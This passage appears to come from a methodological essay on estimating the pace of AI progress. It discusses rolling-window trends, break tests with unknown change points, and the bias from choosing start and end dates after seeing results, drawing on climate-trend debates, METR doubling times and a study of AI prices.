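Better records would at least let researchers count compute in g_R. Chan and colleagues call for data on how companies divide their research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. If companies reported this split and their efficiency gains each year, researchers could measure both growth rates over the same window and compare developers whose compute grew at different speeds.

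## Rolling windows, break tests and the risk of choosing convenient dates

Even with perfect records, researchers would have to decide which years to use. A rolling-window check shows how much that decision matters by re-estimating the rate of progress over successive stretches of the series. A break test checks whether the rate changed. Both methods work best on long series, which AI researchers rarely have, and both mislead when someone picks the dates after seeing the result.

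### Moving a window along a series

To estimate rolling-window trends, a researcher chooses a window length, say five yearly observations, and fits a line to the first five. The researcher then drops the oldest year, adds the next one and fits a new line, repeating this to the end of the series. If progress was steady, a plot of the slopes against the last year of each window should be roughly flat. Model releases come at irregular intervals, so the researcher also has to choose between windows with a fixed number of models and windows with a fixed number of months. Fixed months keep the periods comparable, but a slow year may leave only two or three models in a window.

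In two invented series, efficiency doubles once a year from 2014 to 2019. In one, a single advance in 2020 adds three extra doublings and the old pace then resumes. In the other, efficiency doubles twice a year from 2020 onwards. The five-year slopes, in doublings a year, are:

| Last year of window | One jump in 2020 | Faster rate from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2020 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
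| 2021 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 2022 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2023 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The jump happens in one year, but it raises the slope of all four consecutive windows that contain both 2019 and 2020, so on a plot it looks like four years of fast progress. Up to 2022, it is also hard to distinguish from a lasting acceleration. The difference becomes obvious only in 2023 and 2024, as the windows move past the jump.

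The first reasoning model was released in September 2024. A two-year window that starts after that release became possible only in September 2026, and a three-year window won't be possible until September 2027.

A single bad measurement, by contrast, can make steady progress look like a speed-up followed by a slowdown. If the 2020 observation is one doubling too high, the estimated slope is 0.2 doublings per year too high when 2020 is the last year in the window and 0.2 too low when it is the first.

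Neighbouring windows also share most of their data. Thirteen yearly observations give nine five-year windows, but at most two of them can be separate. If the errors are independent from year to year, the slopes of neighbouring windows have a correlation of 0.4. If shocks last, as the effect of a better training method does, the correlation is 0.81, and chance alone can produce long, smooth waves in the plot. Several high slopes in a row are therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of high slopes from separate windows would be.

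Short windows are also noisy. If observations have independent errors of one doubling each, a five-year slope has a standard error of 0.32 doublings a year. The slopes of two separate windows would have to differ by about 0.9 doublings a year for the difference to be statistically significant, which is as large as the jump's effect at its peak.

A rolling check is worth running because it takes almost no effort and shows which years an average depends on, but its plot isn't a test of whether the rate changed.

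### When the result picks the dates

Many claims about the supposed "hiatus" in global warming relied on trends that started in 1998. That year was exceptionally hot for its time, so starting there lowered the estimated trend.

*Global temperature evolution* examines the related claim that warming slowed between 2001 and 2014. In one widely used record, temperatures rose by 0.0172 °C a year from 1972 to 2000 but only 0.0030 °C a year in the later period. The chance of such a slow trend would be below 2% for a 14-year period picked at random, but people were discussing this period because its trend was slow.

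A fairer calculation estimates how often steady warming would produce at least one stretch that slow. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill simulated 10,000 temperature series, each 43 years long, with a constant trend and ordinary year-to-year noise. In 31% of them, at least one 14-year stretch warmed as slowly as 2001–2014. With NASA's record, where the observed slowdown was milder, the figure was 73%. For 2000–2012, it was 96%.

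The same paper describes how Lewandowsky and colleagues compared the 15-year temperature trends that began in 1998, 1999 and 2000 with all other 15-year trends between 1970 and 2014. They found at least three fluctuations of similar or greater size. The largest was a period of unusually fast warming from 1992 to 2006.

AI estimates involve the same kind of selection. METR's doubling time is 196 days for 2019–2025 (interval 162 to 223) and 131 days since 2023 (interval 107 to 161). The intervals don't quite overlap, but as in the climate case, comparing them would be a valid test of whether progress sped up only if the choice of 2023 had nothing to do with the data. The longer series also contains all the models in the shorter one. An acceleration is still quite likely, given the other evidence for one, but the gap between these intervals makes the evidence look stronger than it is. METR does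 publish the doubling times for several start dates side by side, so readers can see the choice.

This can happen without dishonesty. A researcher may notice that recent models look better, wonder when the improvement began, and choose the start date that shows it most clearly. Every step is reasonable, but the usual confidence interval doesn't account for the dates the researcher considered and rejected.

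### Testing one date or searching over all of them

A break test accounts for this search if the researcher uses the right threshold. For a change in one parameter, the usual test statistic is the estimated change divided by its standard error, then squared. If nothing changed and the researcher fixed the date in advance, the statistic will exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. Someone who tries many dates and keeps the largest statistic has more chances to exceed 3.84 by luck, so the threshold has to be higher.

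Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives thresholds from 100,000 simulations:

| Dates searched | 5% threshold | Change needed, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| One date, fixed in advance | 3.84 | 2.0 |
| Middle 10% of the sample | 5.65 | 2.4 |
| Middle 50% | 7.87 | 2.8 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 2.9 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 3.1 |

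Searches for a break commonly cover the middle 70% of the sample. For this range, Anatolyev and Kosenok (2009), in *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test*, calculated a significance threshold of 8.86 without simulation. At that threshold, a change found by searching has to be about 1.5 times as large to count as significant as a change tested at a date fixed in advance.

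The search leaves out the ends of the series because a break there would have too few observations on one side. For a series of 17 record-setting models, like the one behind Epoch AI's estimate of a break in April 2024, leaving out 15% at each end excludes the first and last two or three models. Forecasters care most about the recent ones.

The release of the first reasoning models is a good reason to test for a break in September 2024, and it doesn't depend on the shape of the data. But a researcher might equally have tested the arrival of AlexNet, the transformer or large language models, so choosing this date still amounts to a small search. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of possible tests. With four candidate events, each test uses a 1.25% level, and its statistic must exceed 6.24. Ho and colleagues made a similar small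 search when they compared five cutoff years, so their one unusual result, for 2017, needed a stricter threshold than a single test would have.

Nearly every series of AI progress has a trend, so Andrews's thresholds don't carry over directly. *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function* (Vogelsang, 1997) extends the method to breaks at an unknown date in a trend. The right threshold depends on whether shocks fade or last. Lasting shocks can push a series away from its old line for years with no change in the underlying rate, and a test designed for shocks that fade may wrongly detect a break. A dozen AI models are far too few to show which kind of shock dominates.

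*Testing for shifts in trend with an integrated or stationary noise component* (Perron and Yabu, 2009) proposes a test with almost the same rate of false alarms whether the noise is integrated or stationary. The break date can be known or unknown. If it is unknown, the test combines the evidence from all candidate dates instead of using only the largest statistic. This test seems the better starting point for AI data.

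Published thresholds also assume large samples, so simulation is safer for a series of 10 or 20 models. The researcher fits a constant rate, generates thousands of artificial series with the real release dates and realistic noise, and runs the full break search on each. The share of artificial series with a break at least as strong as the observed one estimates the chance of a false alarm. If the real series includes only record-setting models, the artificial series should too.

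A search for break dates can find real changes in a trend when the series is long enough. *Global temperature evolution* applies such a search to records that go back to the nineteenth century and finds changes around 1915, in the early 1940s and in the early to mid-1970s, but none after 1980. Each of those changes had decades of data on both sides. AI series cover a few years at most, so a test that finds no break in them is weak evidence of a steady rate.

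### A price index that changed its end date

A recent study of AI prices contains most of these problems, along with a change of dates that its author made after seeing the data. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measures how the price of using AI models changes when their capability stays fixed. (Prices also reflect chips and profit margins, so this isn't purely a measure of algorithmic progress.) The main estimate uses rolling windows of 13 months. In each window, Zhu fits this equation:

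log(price) = constant + β × capability + month effect

Zhu calculates the change in the month effect between the last two months of the window, then moves the window forward a month and repeats the calculation. These monthly changes form an index.

The first version of the paper compared the price per token with the price per completed task, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses. With seven-month windows, the price per token fell by 0.51 log points a year while the price per task rose by 0.47. With 13-month windows, the price per task instead fell faster than the price per token. Zhu kept the seven-month result because the 13-month series contained only five monthly changes, too few under a rule stated in advance. Zhu concluded that the cost of getting work done had stopped falling.

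The revised version withdraws that conclusion. The estimated price per task now rises by 0.79 log points a year with seven-month windows and falls by 0.48 with 13-month windows, but both 95% intervals include zero. Zhu attributes this mainly to the token counts, which Artificial Analysis measured only once, in July or August 2026. The study applies them to every earlier month, so it can't detect any change in how many tokens a given model uses. The rule made the choice of window length more credible, but the data were too weak to show whether the price rose or fell with either length.

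The two series also cover different months. A 13-month window needs twelve months of data before it produces its first monthly change, so its per-task series starts in March 2026, while the seven-month series starts in September 2025. Changing the length of a rolling window can therefore unintentionally change the sample window.

The same thing happens with the price per token:

| Rolling window | Period covered | Fall per year, in log points | 95% interval |
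|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | July 2024 to July 2026 | 0.31 | −0.18 to 0.80 |
| 13 months | January 2025 to July 2026 | 0.50 | 0.11 to 0.87 |
| 25 months | January 2026 to July 2026 | −0.06 | −0.48 to 0.33 |

Most of the gap between the second and last rows comes from including or excluding 2025. The negative fall in the last row is a rise, and the 13-month index also didn't fall over its last seven months, so the two window lengths roughly agree about 2026.

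Zhu still concludes that quality-adjusted prices per token fell faster than conventional statistics would show. In the main sample, the fall is 0.51 log points a year, compared with 0.07 under the method statistical agencies usually apply to software. That method tracks the price of each existing product, so it misses the gain when a better model arrives at the old price.

The first version put the fall at 0.73 a year, using data up to August 2026. August was the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones, and the index fell by nearly a third that month. Yet among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median change was zero. Zhu attributed the drop to the change of source and moved the end date back to July.

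The new date was chosen after the result was known, overruling an earlier rule that would have kept August. The change is still easy to defend because there is specific evidence that the August data were faulty, the paper reports both figures and discloses the change, and the new date makes the headline result smaller.

The start date also affects the rate, which drops from 0.51 to 0.43 if the series starts in February 2025 instead of January. Two of the 18 monthly changes account for half of the total fall in prices. The revised figures imply that prices fell by about 0.89 log points a year during 2025 and then stopped falling. Zhu therefore says the rate describes only these months and can't support a forecast.

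With the period fixed, estimated rates range from 0.34 to 0.89, depending on the treatment of measurement error and the set of linking benchmarks. The choice of dates adds less uncertainty than this. A stable result across start dates would therefore be weak evidence that the capability scale is reliable.

### The case for long windows and for short ones

The usual argument for a long window is that it gives a more precise estimate. Ho and colleagues assumed one rate of progress for 2012 to 2023 because they had too few models in each year to estimate more than one. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts for other technologies improved as the window grew.

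A long window also averages over more inventions. Suppose that efficiency normally doubles once a year, but that every eighth year an advance adds three extra doublings. The long-run rate is 1 + 3/8, or about 1.4 doublings a year. Five-year windows would give estimates from 1.0 to 1.6, depending on whether they included an advance.

The most likely outcome for next year is 1.0, since seven years in eight bring no such advance, but 1.4 is the better estimate for the next two decades. If AI progress works like this, a short window can accurately reflect current conditions and still be a poor basis for a long forecast. But even the longest AI series contain few such advances to average over. A window from 2012 to 2026 includes the transformer, reasoning models and perhaps one or two others of similar importance.

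Short windows are meant to reflect current conditions, which is why Tadepalli chose METR's trend since 2023 over the longer one. Zhu used 13-month windows to detect changes within the period. The extra price that buyers paid for a more capable model roughly halved between the first window and the last, and a single regression over the whole period would have averaged that change away.

For efficiency, Tadepalli does the opposite and combines his recent price estimate with three that cover much longer periods, because the recent one comes from a small set of models over a short time. Differences in precision partly reconcile the two choices. METR's trend since 2023 has a fairly narrow interval, so he loses little precision by using it, while the recent price estimate is too uncertain to use alone.

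Combining estimates in this way gives a more reliable result than either part alone if the rate stayed the same, but if it changed, the average of the old and new rates may not describe any period. Most AI series are too short to show whether the rate changed, so a sensible default is to use the longest window with consistent measurement for the main estimate and to report a recent window next to it. The recent window should become the main estimate only when evidence from outside the series, such as a new training method, suggests that the older data describe a different process.

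### Reporting the dates

The most useful addition to a published rate is a grid with the rates for many start and end dates. A small one is possible with four models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using two-point rates in index points a year:

| Start | To Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | To GPT-5 (August 2025) | To Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
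| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | | 17.7 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | | | 14.9 |

In the grid, all the windows that start in June 2024 or later give between 15 and 18 points a year, so the estimate of the recent pace doesn't depend much on the dates. The windows that start with GPT-4 give between 3 and 11, because the slow period after its release makes up a different share of each. The estimated size of the acceleration therefore depends heavily on where the earlier period begins. A full version of the grid would fit a line for every pair of start and end dates that leaves enough models, and would give an uncertainty interval for each rate.

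A grid also makes it easy to quote whichever number suits an argument. The researcher should therefore state and justify the main window before calculating any rates. Epoch AI did something similar with the six-month horizon for its forecasting errors, which was a compromise between a realistic forecasting distance and the short period its data covered. A rule for the end date, such as the last complete quarter before the analysis, also helps because it prevents a researcher from waiting for one more record or ending the window just after one.

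Zhu's August data show that such rules sometimes fail. When one does, the paper should report results under both the original rule and the new dates, and explain why the dates changed.

The first and last models influence a slope the most, so the report should also give the rate with each left out in turn. This would show, for example, whether an acceleration depends on one early model with an uncertain compute figure. For a daily series, it makes more sense to leave out whole blocks of data, as Epoch AI did, because neighbouring days contain nearly the same information.

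A comparison should use the same method for every window, so that a difference between methods isn't mistaken for a change in the rate of progress. Where that is impossible, applying both methods to even one shared year would give some idea of how much their estimates differ.

Some dates follow from a stated rule. Hernandez and Brown had to start with AlexNet, the first system to reach their target accuracy. Zhu's price series begins with the first month in which at least three providers had observed prices, under a rule registered before the estimation. Someone else could apply either rule without knowing the results and arrive at the same date. A date picked for effect fails that test because the only reason for it is the estimate it produces. "Since GPT-4" and "since the start of 2024" both sound natural, so a researcher who uses one should explain why the other wasn't suitable.

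A forced date can bias a result as badly as a convenient one, but readers who know the rule that set it can often work out the direction of the bias. For example, a series that has to begin with a landmark model probably understates long-run progress, while one that begins with an unusually inefficient model overstates it.
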